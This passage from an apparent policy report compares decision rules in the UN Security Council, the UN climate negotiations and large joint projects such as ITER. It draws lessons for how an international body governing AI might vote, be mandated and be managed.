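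The mandate expired the next day. The Associated Press's *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* (2026) reported that the UN would send home about 160 military observers, withdraw 180 civilian and affiliated staff and close about 13 sites. Morocco welcomed the mission's end. The Polisario Front had thanked Russia for its veto, but it regretted the loss of the mission.

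Both drafts would have kept the peacekeepers in place until at least the end of April 2027, but they were removed in October 2026 because the Council deadlocked. This was possible because their mandate had an expiry date, which allows one permanent member to end a mission by vetoing its renewal. China did this to a UN mission in North Macedonia in 1999, and the Iran panel ended the same way in September. The sanctions on Iraq had no expiry date, so a veto could prolong them.

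AI inspectors might need similar mandates. If members had to renew the inspectors' authority every year, any government with a veto could end inspections it disliked by blocking the renewal. A permanent mandate would remove that risk but could lock in outdated methods. The rules could instead let a majority renew the mandate but require broader support for new powers.

### Vetoes that leave no record

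A permanent member can often block or weaken a resolution without casting a veto. If it threatens one, or other governments expect one, the sponsors may weaken their draft or never put it to a vote. Diplomats call this a hidden or pocket veto. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where permanent members used such threats to prevent meaningful action against atrocities. The table counts no veto for Kosovo in 1999, when NATO countries intervened without asking the Council for authorisation because they expected a Russian veto and possibly a Chinese one.

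Nobody knows how many hidden vetoes there have been. Governments usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they think it will pass, so an abandoned draft may leave no public trace. Diplomats sometimes describe explicit threats afterwards, but a private hint is much harder to confirm, and the country accused of it may deny it. Security Council Report proposes that a think tank or university regularly interview Council members and record who threatened what, and how.

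The 2025 text on Western Sahara may be an example. *Last-minute deal on a final text, but divisions remain* (2025), an account by the pro-Sahrawi campaign No te olvides del Sahara Occidental that relies on diplomatic leaks, reports that the United States softened its draft, mainly because of Russian objections. Russia then abstained, and the mission got another year. If the account is right, the threat of a veto weakened the 2025 compromise. That compromise was still better for the peacekeepers than the actual veto in 2026, which led to no agreement.

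The official count of vetoes leaves out many cases in which the veto mattered, but it also includes vetoes of drafts that their sponsors never expected to pass. Russia has argued that many vetoes come from tactical contests in which countries want to make an opponent look bad. Russia has an interest in saying so, but the tactic is plausible. Some of the rise in vetoes since 2015 may come from governments forcing votes on hopeless drafts that they would once have dropped.

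### Would excluding most countries have prevented the deadlock?

Vetoes became rare after the Cold War and common again later, and relations between the great powers fit this pattern better than the voting rule or the number of countries in the UN. In the 1990s the United States was dominant, the permanent members got on relatively well, and they blocked only ten drafts, the fewest of any decade in the UN's history. Since then Russia and the United States have opposed each other over Syria and Ukraine, and China has cast vetoes more often, always alongside Russia since 2007. The voting rule cannot explain the changes, because the same five seats have carried a veto since 1946. The number of countries cannot explain them either, because about thirty joined in the 1990s, when vetoes were rare.

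Elected members have caused little of the deadlock. No elected member voted against 24 of the 37 drafts vetoed between 2015 and 2024, and only one voted against each of the other 13. These numbers slightly understate their opposition, because many abstained and because drafts that won fewer than nine votes failed without a veto and so aren't counted. Elected members may also vote under pressure, since countries tend to receive more foreign aid while they serve on the Council. Still, they could not have blocked any of these drafts by themselves.

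Widening the UN did affect which countries used the veto. The legal scholar Michael Scharf, whose work Security Council Report cites, divides the Cold War into two periods. Until 1965 most UN members leaned towards the West, and the Soviet Union vetoed often while the United States never did. Decolonisation then brought in many new states, and the United States was in the minority more often. It cast its first veto in 1970 and has cast more than any other country since. A country rarely needs a veto when the majority is usually on its side. If most countries in an AI body wanted tighter limits than the United States did, each new member that shared their view would give Washington more reason to insist on a veto or stay out.

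Russia blocked 28 of the 37 drafts vetoed in the Security Council between 2015 and 2024, ten of them together with China, and the United States blocked the other nine. A body without Russia and China would have avoided many of these vetoes, which is the best evidence in the Council's record for a coalition of democracies. But the coalition's decisions would not have bound Russia or China, and several of the blocked drafts were about Russia's own actions. A coalition that governed AI would likewise leave Chinese developers outside its rules.

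Democracies also use vetoes, sometimes against each other's wishes. In June and September 2025 the United States vetoed draft resolutions on the war in Gaza that all 14 other members supported, including France and the United Kingdom. Between 1974 and 1981 the United States, France and the United Kingdom jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and on Namibia, which South Africa occupied. The three had strong economic ties with South Africa and argued that punishing its government would be counterproductive. Similarly, an AI coalition might struggle to restrain a company that mattered to its leading members' economies.

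The General Assembly, where no member has a veto, has acted on several questions that permanent members blocked in the Council. In 2016 it set up an institution to collect evidence of serious crimes in Syria, and in 2023 it set up another to find out what had happened to people missing there. In 2022 it recommended a register of war damage in Ukraine, which the Council of Europe created six months later. Under a 1950 procedure called "Uniting for Peace", nine Council members can send a blocked question to the Assembly, and permanent members can't veto the move.

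A body of 193 countries can therefore make decisions. But the Assembly can only make recommendations on matters of peace and security, so a government that loses a vote can ignore the result. States might not have accepted majority voting in the Assembly if its decisions had bound them. Its record gives good reason to think that many countries can create investigative bodies or collect evidence by majority vote, but is little help in judging whether they could order the United States or China to stop training an AI model.

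### The case for the veto

The veto's defenders think the Council does part of its job by not acting, so they do not count every blocked resolution as a failure. If a majority could order action against a permanent member, that member might leave the UN or end up at war with it. The veto lets each permanent member block action it sees as a serious threat before either happens.

The Korean War gives this argument some support. The communist government in Beijing did not take over China's seat, and the veto that came with it, until 1971. In 1951 the General Assembly called on states to help the UN's forces in Korea, who were fighting Chinese troops. The veto is supposed to prevent roughly this kind of conflict between the UN and a major power. But this is only one case, and it is hard to credit the veto with the absence of a world war since 1945, because nuclear weapons also gave the great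 powers strong reasons to avoid fighting each other.

Critics reply that this protection harms other countries. A great power can veto Council action against itself or its friends and carry on as before. Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine while its army continued to advance. A state with a veto over AI safety rules could likewise protect its own developers while the risks they created spread abroad. The American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy excluded the veto to keep states from shielding themselves in this way. But an AI body that refused the United States and China a veto might lose them, and it could do little about frontier models without them.

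The Council still decides a great deal. By 30 January 2026 it had adopted 2,815 resolutions, or nearly 11 for every vetoed draft, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026). That ratio overstates the Council's effectiveness, because it leaves out hidden vetoes and counts a routine renewal the same as a decision about a war. But some resolutions were important even to governments that vetoed other drafts on the same subject. The United Kingdom vetoed seven drafts on Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s and 1970s, yet the Council imposed an arms embargo in 1966 and comprehensive economic sanctions in 1968. It imposed an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977, four days after Western permanent members jointly vetoed three drafts in one day.

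A veto can also be a step in bargaining. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a renewal of cross-border aid to Syria, but Council members then agreed on a text that continued the aid. Denmark later suggested that pressure from the ten elected members had helped. A member of an AI body might similarly use a veto to win changes to a testing rule, provided the body had time for longer negotiations.

### Why reform has changed little

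An amendment to the UN Charter needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. Any permanent member can therefore block a proposal to abolish or limit its own veto. Governments have discussed reform in a dedicated negotiating forum since 2009, and in 2024 world leaders promised to intensify efforts to agree on the veto's future, but the rule has not changed. Anyone who gives a country a veto over AI decisions as a temporary concession should expect the same difficulty in taking it back, unless the founding treaty sets a date for the veto to end.

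Other reforms rely on voluntary restraint. France and Mexico have asked the permanent members not to use vetoes in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states support them. A separate code of conduct has the support of 130 states, including France and the United Kingdom. Those two countries have not cast a veto since 1989, so they give up little by promising restraint. The other three permanent members still use vetoes and have refused to support the code.

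The best-known change came in April 2022, when Liechtenstein and its partners persuaded the General Assembly to debate every new veto. The Assembly must meet within ten working days of the veto unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. The United States co-sponsored the resolution despite holding a veto itself. Security Council Report suggests that the United States wanted to draw attention to Russia's vetoes on Ukraine, and that it had less to fear from the change because the Assembly already debated Israel and the Palestinians regularly. Permanent members do not have to explain their vetoes at these meetings, but by the time of the study, every member that had cast a veto under the new procedure had chosen to speak.

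The Assembly held 13 of these debates by the end of 2025. They let smaller countries question the permanent members in public, which can embarrass a government, but they cannot overturn a veto. They also did not reduce the number of vetoes. Permanent members blocked seven drafts in 2024, more than in any year since 1986. Some might have cast even more vetoes without the debates, but there is no good way to tell. At the debate on the Iran panel, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that the initiative "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action," according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). In November 2026 the Assembly spent two days discussing the veto on Western Sahara while the UN was already withdrawing its mission, as No te olvides del Sahara Occidental's *La MINURSO desaparece, pero la responsabilidad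 de la ONU permanece* (2026) recounts.

The Charter already contains a stronger limit, which governments have mostly stopped observing. Article 27(3) requires any Council member that is a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, though not from votes on sanctions or force. Members complied eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar found 16 violations between 1952 and 1990. This is partly because the Charter does not define "party to a dispute". The permanent members also have little reason to demand that another one abstain, since they could later face the same demand.

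Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution in March 2026 to define the term and revive the duty to abstain, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). An AI treaty could contain a similar rule that stopped a government from voting on whether a developer in its country had broken safety standards. The treaty would need to specify exactly when a government must abstain, and let someone other than that government decide whether the rule applied, to keep the rule from falling out of use as Article 27(3) did.

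## What has consensus done to the climate negotiations?

The members of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which governments signed in 1992, meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP) and take almost all their decisions by consensus. Nearly 200 governments can therefore try to block a decision, compared with the five that can veto one in the Security Council. Nobody designed the talks to give every country a veto, but they come closer to it than the Security Council does. At the 2022 conference, the delegate from Bangladesh complained that consensus led to "lowest common denominator" outcomes.

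### How the talks ended up without a voting rule

The Convention required its members to adopt rules of procedure by consensus at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995. The secretariat based its draft on earlier environmental treaties and the practice of the General Assembly. Draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds vote only after efforts to reach consensus had failed. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, describes this rule as unremarkable for a UN body. Negotiators had worked under the same rule while writing the Convention but had never used it.

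Before the Berlin conference, members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, began to argue that substantive decisions should always require consensus. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led the group, which also included Nigeria and Iran. They had a lot to lose from a vote. Most governments thought the Convention too weak, and Germany and an alliance of small island states had already proposed protocols with binding limits on developed countries' emissions. If two thirds of the Convention's members could adopt a protocol, the oil exporters would probably be too few to stop it.

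American lobbyists with links to fossil-fuel and car companies advised the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates. The best known belonged to the Global Climate Coalition and the Climate Council, whose chief lawyer was Don Pearlman. According to Depledge, lobbyists passed the delegates notes or whispered to them during plenary meetings, and the delegates then raised one objection after another. Raúl Estrada Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, eventually banned anyone without a government badge from the floor, which worked until delegates had mobile phones.

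The lobbyists would have needed more than a third of the members to block a decision under a two-thirds rule, but under consensus they needed only one or two governments willing to speak for them. A company would find it just as easy to stop an AI safety rule in a consensus body.

Like the oil exporters, the United States, France and other donors wanted a veto. They insisted on consensus for decisions about money because developing countries could always outvote them. Negotiators were moving towards a compromise that would require majorities of both donors and recipients for financial decisions, but the United States and some EU countries refused it. OPEC then proposed letting three quarters of the members decide everything, including money. Developing countries liked the idea, and OPEC could be confident that the donors would reject it. *Framework for the Future* (Kemp, 2014), which draws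 on interviews with officials and negotiators, attributes the final block to Saudi Arabia alone. But several leading democracies had also refused to be outvoted, and they would presumably want the same protection if they were paying for an international AI project.

The members still apply the draft rules at every conference, except for rule 42, on voting, so they fall back on consensus. They can amend the Convention by a three-quarters majority, but only because the treaty itself allows it. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using this power to introduce voting. But an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so some members might have worked by majority vote while others still worked by consensus. The proposal never won enough support, and Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need* that the members put it on hold again when the 2026 conference opened.

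The founders of an AI body could avoid this by putting the voting rule in the founding treaty, though some governments might then not sign. If they leave the rule for the first meeting and need consensus to adopt it, a government that gains from having no rule can block it for decades.

### Consensus without a definition

The climate talks have never formally defined consensus. In practice, a presiding officer brings down the gavel and declares that there are no objections. Sometimes a country does object, and the officer has to decide whether to acknowledge the objection. The cases below come from Depledge's history.

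| Decision | Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Convention, 1992 | A few countries, mainly OPEC members, and Malaysia | The chair adopted it anyway |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Six countries | The conference did not adopt it |
| Cancún Agreements, 2010 | Bolivia | The president overruled Bolivia |
| Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, 2012 | Russia, with support from Belarus and Ukraine | The president ignored Russia's request to speak |
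| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Nicaragua asked to speak | The president adopted it without acknowledging the request |
| Text welcoming a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, Katowice, 2018 | Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States | The objectors blocked the text |
| Call for a "phaseout" of coal, Glasgow, 2021 | Mainly China, India and South Africa | Negotiators changed it to "phase down" |

At Cancún the president, Patricia Espinosa, told delegates that "consensus does not mean unanimity", which leaves open how many countries must object to block a proposal. Six were enough at Copenhagen and three at Katowice, but three failed at Doha and one failed at Cancún. Power probably explains part of the difference, since the United States objected at Katowice. The stakes also differed, because giving way at Doha would have meant losing a treaty amendment, while at Katowice it meant only weaker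 wording about a report.

Overruling a country can lead it to obstruct later talks. In 2013 Russia refused to accept the agenda of one of the Convention's working bodies unless it included an item on decision-making, and the body lost its entire two-week session. Kemp, who was watching, heard the delegate from Tuvalu compare this to "crashing the car to prove the seatbelts don't work".

Consensus therefore gives each country less than a full veto. Whether an objection blocks a decision depends on which country objects and who is chairing. A chair who could overrule Bolivia on AI safety might not dare to overrule the United States or China.

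### Belém and Antalya

The 2023 COP in Dubai was the first whose main decision called for a transition away from fossil fuels. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, more than 80 countries wanted to add a roadmap for this transition, according to *COP30*, an assessment by the climate think tank E3G. An early draft contained options for a roadmap, but later drafts left it out, according to *COP30 decisions* by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Negotiators said that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Russia would never accept it. The climate news site Carbon Brief reported that supporters settled for roadmaps that the Brazilian presidency would prepare outside the formal talks. According to the research organisation WRI, the conference also set a target of tripling finance for adapting to climate change, so the members could still agree on something that mattered to poorer countries.

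A year later, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, became the first COP since Copenhagen to end without an overall agreement, after supporters of stronger action rejected the proposed deal. The talks ran two days over and ended on 22 November 2026, making it the longest COP in history. Turkey held the presidency jointly with Australia, which led the negotiations. Their proposed "Antalya pact" had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours. The Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize and Panama were among them, according to Goodfellow (2026) in *The COP We Need #6*, a blog that argues for majority voting.

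The conference did not fail completely, because consensus let members complete a lot of routine work while they disagreed about the main point. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* lists decisions on the Adaptation Fund, carbon markets and the rules for a programme on climate finance. Members also extended by three years a programme to help workers and communities through the transition. Carbon Brief calls some of the results limited or procedural, and members put off several harder questions, including guidance on national climate pledges and how they make decisions.

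### Who blocked the Antalya pact?

The EU blames the oil exporters for the outcome of COP31. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a group led by Saudi Arabia, with Russia, blocked any wording on fossil fuels. More than 130 countries then refused the remaining text. The EU's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called the outcome "a step backwards on science and ambition", according to The Brussels Times' *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels* (2026).

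Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the pact's collapse. They write for Third World Network, which follows the talks from developing countries' perspective. In their account, the EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries were ready to accept the pact despite their disappointment on finance, and more than 100 did not support the roadmap. They also report that an EU minister pressed a developing country in a threatening tone. Part of their account comes from unnamed sources.

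Both numbers seem to come from counting whole blocs rather than individual countries. The Convention has 198 members, so if 130 were on one side and 100 on the other, at least 32 were counted twice. Some countries may have disliked both the roadmap and the pact. Chatterjee and Kung describe small island states and very poor countries on each side, so counting whole groups will miscount some members.

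People close to the presidency gave Hürriyet Daily News another version, in which Saudi Arabia accepted a mention of fossil fuels taken from earlier decisions and the EU then objected to provisions on trade. But Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, said afterwards that Saudi Arabia had insisted "these words must be out". *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) quotes him and also OPEC's secretary general, who defended the text because it recalled the whole Dubai decision. The two versions could both be true if Saudi Arabia accepted a general reference to Dubai but rejected the explicit words.

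The accounts agree that the oil exporters would have accepted the final text and that the EU would not. Saudi Arabia and its allies had used their power earlier, while the presidency was writing the draft, much as a permanent member of the Security Council uses a hidden veto. The EU and the island states used their power publicly, at the end. A record of formal objections would make the EU look like the main obstacle, although it was objecting to cuts that others had already secured.

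Under the law of the least ambitious program, we would expect the countries keenest on climate action to accept a weak text rather than none. But at Antalya, the Dubai decision would still stand if they rejected the proposed pact. The pact mentioned that decision but didn't repeat its words on fossil fuels, and it set a target and a deadline for carbon capture, a technology the oil industry favours. Signing it might have weakened a commitment the keen countries already had. Tuvalu and several African and Latin American countries seem to have reasoned similarly when they blocked the Copenhagen Accord.

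### Would a vote have helped?

Before the end of COP31, Panama warned in a letter that it would object to any decision that did not open a path to majority voting when consensus fails. It was threatening to block decisions until other countries agreed to limit every country's power to do so. Vanuatu's climate minister also blamed consensus, and Tuvalu asked members to examine ways of voting.

But a vote would not necessarily have given these countries what they wanted. If all 198 members voted, a two-thirds majority would require 132 votes. At Belém, about 80 countries openly backed the roadmap, which is less than half the membership, though some silent ones might have joined them. At Antalya, the EU's figure of more than 130 countries would have been about enough to adopt a stronger text, but that text would have failed if Chatterjee and Kung's figure is closer to the truth. If the hundred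 or more countries they describe had all voted for the pact, it could have passed by the simple majority Panama asked for, even though Panama rejected the text.

Kemp, who argues for majority voting, thinks the possibility of a vote changes how countries negotiate. A government that can block a decision alone has little reason to compromise, but it has reason to settle early if it expects to lose a vote. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, for instance, can vote but have always reached consensus. In the climate talks in 2012, members argued for weeks over who should chair the group that later negotiated the Paris Agreement, until a South African ambassador threatened to call a vote, which the rules allow on such procedural questions. They then agreed to appoint two co-chairs without a vote.

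Kemp proposes different majorities for different decisions. Procedural decisions would need a simple majority, and most substantive decisions would need three quarters. A new protocol would need support from three quarters of the members, and those members would have to account for more than half of the emissions the Convention covers. Financial decisions would need support from a majority of countries and from countries that contribute a majority of the money, much like the compromise the United States and some EU countries refused in the 1990s.

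Kemp also sketches a system that weights votes by population, efforts to cut emissions and vulnerability to climate change. Population and effort each count for about 43% of a country's vote and vulnerability for 13%. With the data he used, the EU's members together would hold about 25% of the votes, China 9%, India 9% and the United States under 3%. Kemp presents this as an ideal and does not expect governments to accept it, and the United States certainly would not. An AI body that weighted votes by population or by exposure to harm would have the same trouble recruiting the United States, which has the most powerful developers.

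Some of Kemp's interviewees doubted that an outvoted country would carry out a decision it had opposed. He replies that the other countries could reward compliance, for example with access to carbon markets or with money for cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. That might work on a poor country, but a rich oil exporter needs neither. The wording in dispute at Antalya also contained little to enforce, because a call to move away from fossil fuels does not require any particular government to close an oil field by a given date. It serves mainly as a signal to investors and politicians. A majority could send that signal without Saudi Arabia's agreement, but investors might take it less seriously if the largest producers had voted against it.

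Kemp's other answer is that it may not matter if some countries leave. He would accept a strict agreement with fewer members, hoping that more would join later. He thinks it is better still to let countries opt out of single topics, much as Cihon and colleagues suggest for military AI, because different governments block different things. In 2013 India and Saudi Arabia stopped action on certain refrigerant gases and soot, while Singapore was the main opponent of limits on aviation and shipping fuel. Kemp concedes that countries outside an agreement could free-ride on it or attract the polluting industries that its members had restricted. He would use incentives or penalties to counter this.

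### Why the rule has survived

Kemp expected that only a crisis would break the habit of consensus. The collapse at Antalya was a serious crisis, and on 3 December 2026 the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced reforms. The secretariat will advise each presidency more closely, plan across several conferences and do more diplomacy between them. The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) points out that these changes keep consensus. Only the members, not Stiell, can change that rule.

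Many governments like having a veto. When Kemp wrote, the EU supported majority voting in principle, but many of its officials wanted some form of weighting. Other developed countries feared that poorer ones would unite and outvote them on money. The United States, China and India took no clear public position. Kemp suspects they opposed voting and were content to let Saudi Arabia do the objecting. This makes it hard to know how many governments would defend consensus if Saudi Arabia stopped objecting.

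The one shortcut is for a determined president to declare the voting rule adopted over a few objections, as presidents have done with other decisions. This is possible because the talks have no definition of consensus. Kemp thinks the move would probably survive a legal challenge, since neither Bolivia nor Russia went to court after being overruled. Politically, it would be much riskier than overruling Bolivia was, because the objectors would lose their protection in every later dispute, and Russia has already wrecked a two-week session over a much smaller matter.

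### What the members achieved anyway

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait opposed rule 42 because they wanted to stop a strong protocol, yet members adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, with binding targets for developed countries. They also adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 and later its detailed rules. Depledge accepts that the lack of a voting rule prevented none of these, but thinks progress has been slower without one. Members have dropped, weakened or postponed many decisions because of a handful of objections. However, consensus did not cause every later failure. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but did not ratify it, and a majority vote at a COP would not have changed the votes in the US Senate.

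The agreements' effect on warming is difficult to estimate. Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, states that the world would be heading for well over 4°C of warming without cooperation through the UN, compared with about 2.6°C if countries carry out all their current pledges. He runs the organisation whose work he is judging, and nobody can observe a world without it. Some of the improvement surely comes from cheap renewable power, which countries would have bought without any treaty, although the treaties may have encouraged them to invest in it sooner. The UN's environment agency now considers it unavoidable that warming will pass 1.5°C, the Paris Agreement's more ambitious limit.

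The climate talks have produced more than "deadlock" suggests, but too slowly for the problem they were meant to solve. Governments took about 20 years to get from Kyoto to the Paris Agreement and most of its detailed rules. If Amodei is even roughly right about the pace of AI, negotiations over AI could take a tenth as long and still finish too late.

### Working around the holdouts

Countries that could not get what they wanted through consensus have formed groups outside the formal talks. Colombia and the Netherlands agreed to host a first conference on the transition away from fossil fuels in April 2026. Ireland and Tuvalu will co-host another, according to the parliamentary record in VoterConnect.ie's *COP31* (2026). At Antalya, about 80 countries signed a pledge that electricity should supply 35% of the energy people use by 2035. The presidency had also included electrification in the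 main pact, which failed.

The pledge is evidence that a willing group can agree where the full membership cannot. But it is voluntary, and because it does not define clean electricity, a country could presumably help meet the target by burning more coal in power stations. The EU signed it anyway. Even without a Saudi veto, the countries that wanted stricter terms accepted a weak text to attract more signatures.

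These groups have not replaced the COPs, where several of them began and where they can still recruit members. AI governance could also combine a universal forum for common rules with smaller groups of countries willing to do more. The smaller groups would have a harder job than their climate counterparts. If 80 countries burn less oil, each tonne of emissions they avoid slows warming a little, whatever Saudi Arabia does. But one untested AI model from a country outside the group could still do most of the damage that members were trying to prevent by testing their own models carefully.

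## What made some large international technical projects slower than others?

Governments that build a machine together can't settle a dispute by making a text vaguer, as climate negotiators often can, because the parts have to fit. If many countries developed AGI jointly, they too would have to divide up contracts and decide who gives the engineers orders. Three earlier projects handled these problems in different ways. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), smashes protons together. Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

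| | ITER | CERN, for the LHC | Intelsat, to 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 7, counting the EU as one | 19 at approval in 1994 | About a dozen in 1964, more than 60 by 1969 |
| Voting | Weighted votes if consensus fails, but unanimity in practice in 2013 | One vote each, with a simple majority for most matters | Weighted by use, with a US majority |
| Who pays | Europe almost half, the others equal shares, mostly in parts | Members, mainly in cash, by national income | Members, in cash, by use |
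| Who builds | Firms that each member chooses | Mostly firms that CERN chooses | Firms that win a competition |
| Who manages | A central office with little power over members | CERN's own staff | COMSAT, an American company |
| Dates | Expected in 2016, now 2034 | Expected in 2005, first beams in 2008 | US commitment in 1961, first satellite in 1965, global coverage in 1969 |
| Cost | Tripled to at least €16 billion by 2014 and still rising | 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator, plus about 18% by 2001 | COMSAT raised $200 million from investors |

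### How ITER divided the work

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold extremely hot hydrogen away from the walls. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to cooperate on fusion in 1985. ITER's present members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

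ITER's members pay mostly with finished parts, known as contributions in kind. *ITER Status of In-Kind Procurement* (2015), a set of slides about the project, puts the share at 84%, with 16% in cash. Each member's own agency hires and pays firms. A central office, the ITER Organization, assembles the parts in France.

The members chose this arrangement because each wanted its own industry to learn how to build fusion reactors. *A Star in a Bottle* (Khatchadourian, 2014) reports that they competed for the most advanced parts and divided them in ways that suited politics better than engineering. The vacuum vessel has to be almost perfectly symmetrical, so a single manufacturer should have built it, but the members split its nine segments between Korea and Europe. When European engineers with decades of experience offered to build the reactor's inner wall, a Chinese official protested that it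 was arrogant to assume China couldn't make a wall, and China got part of the work.

ITER's design was still unfinished when construction began, so engineers kept changing it. A change to one part often made another part more expensive for a different country. ITER had no common budget that would have let a manager approve the change and cover the cost, so the agencies argued. For example, the design called for welding some features of the vessel, but the Europeans decided on bolts, which were cheaper. Europe was also paying for the building, and it complained about the cost of more than 80,000 steel plates that engineers wanted in the walls to hold equipment. The plates had to be placed in advance because many of the walls can't be safely drilled later.

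ITER's central office could do little more than use persuasion to settle these disputes. Its head of design integration had 28 people to check a machine with ten million parts. Science (2014) reported that an agency that disliked an instruction could bypass the managers and appeal to its delegate on the ITER Council, the project's governing body. Disputes over the design stopped work on the reactor's foundations for eight months from June 2013.

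Delays also spread from one member to the others, because workers have to install many parts in a fixed order. If each of seven members had a 90% chance of delivering on time, the chance that all seven would do so would be 48% (0.9⁷). The odds would be the same for a project with seven contractors, but its manager could usually fine or replace a late contractor, while ITER's managers could not replace a member.

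ITER ran into this problem with its central solenoid, a thousand-ton magnet that the United States was building with Japanese cable. The magnet has to survive 60,000 pulses, but in 2010 the first Japanese samples were degrading after 6,000. American officials found a supplier in New Jersey whose material did well in tests and urged Japan to buy it, but Japan refused. After more than two years of discussion and trials, a more tightly twisted Japanese cable finally worked. The brittle metal in the cable would have caused trouble in any project, but a manager free to choose the supplier could probably have solved the problem sooner.

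Contributions in kind also exposed the schedule to each member's domestic politics. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that the US government asked Congress for $150 million for the following year, partly because ITER had no reliable schedule. The head of the American part of the project warned that such a small sum would delay the schedule further. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the US could not set firm cost and schedule targets for its own share, partly because these depended on ITER's unreliable schedule.

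### The 2013 assessment

The ITER agreement requires a review of the project's management every two years. Three Americans led by William Madia, a former director of two US national laboratories, carried out the 2013 review. They warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control." The Council let only some senior managers and Council members read the full report, but the *New Yorker* published a leaked summary.

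Reviewers of the ITER fusion project found that its Council acted only on unanimous decisions, which had a devastating effect on cost and schedule, *Science* reported. They also found that the management was inflexible and had too many senior people, partly because the mix of nationalities had to match the members' shares of the funding. They recommended cutting the number of senior managers by at least half, choosing a new director-general faster, setting a realistic schedule and strengthening engineering oversight of the whole machine, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014).

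An Indian team had already raised many of the same problems in 2011. This supports the three reviewers, whose criticism might look partisan because they all came from a country that was threatening to leave. Paul-Henri Rebut, the French physicist who led an earlier version of the project, had also complained to the US Congress in the 1990s that consensus produced lowest-common-denominator decisions.

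The treaty required unanimity only on certain issues, according to the clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Council Clause in Contracts*. On other issues, members had to try to reach consensus and, if they failed, vote with weights that reflected their contributions. The Council could therefore have overruled a reluctant member on these issues, but it did not. Many environmental bodies similarly rely on consensus even when their treaties allow a vote.

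Voting might not have helped much, because a member that lost a vote could still deliver its part late or cut its funding, and the others could not quickly make the part themselves. Supplying an essential part therefore gives a member something close to a veto, whatever the treaty's voting rules.

ITER's director-general, Osamu Motojima, asked the Council for more authority and for central management of construction (Motojima, 2013). The members' agencies would not give up control until they trusted the central office more, but the office needed more control to work better.

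### The 2024 schedule and progress since

When ITER began in earnest in 2006, its members expected to finish it in 2016. That date slipped to 2018 and then to 2020. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2016 that the ITER Council had moved the first test to December 2025. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed to start research in 2034.

ITER's latest delay is shorter than nine years in practice, because the 2025 test would have been a brief, low-energy run of an incomplete machine. Later milestones give a fairer comparison. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), running the magnets at full energy moved from 2033 to 2036. Fusion with deuterium and tritium, the mixture of heavy hydrogen needed for full power, moved from 2035 to 2039, which is 54 years after Reagan and Gorbachev's agreement.

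Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the new plan would cost an extra €5 billion. Nobody knows the total, because members don't report what they spend on their parts. They value the parts in a special unit of account, and according to the 2015 slides, real costs may be several times the official value. Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*, cites European auditors who put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, while Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts the whole project at €22 billion. Europe pays less than half of the construction costs, so the two figures must cover different things.

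ITER attributes the delay to the pandemic, the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before, poor quality and overoptimistic planning. A presentation by Becoulet, an ITER scientist, adds late deliveries and problems with the regulator. Managers had expected a large magnet coil and a section of the vessel in 2017, but these were not ready until 2020, according to Scientific American. In 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly over radiation shielding. The project then had to repair defects in parts it had already received. *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks*, in Physics Today, gives the expected repair time as two years.

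The division of work among members is not among these explanations, but ITER's managers depend on those members and may be reluctant to criticise them. Late and faulty parts could result from the difficulty of making first-of-a-kind components, or from dividing the work among countries, which makes the components harder to check.

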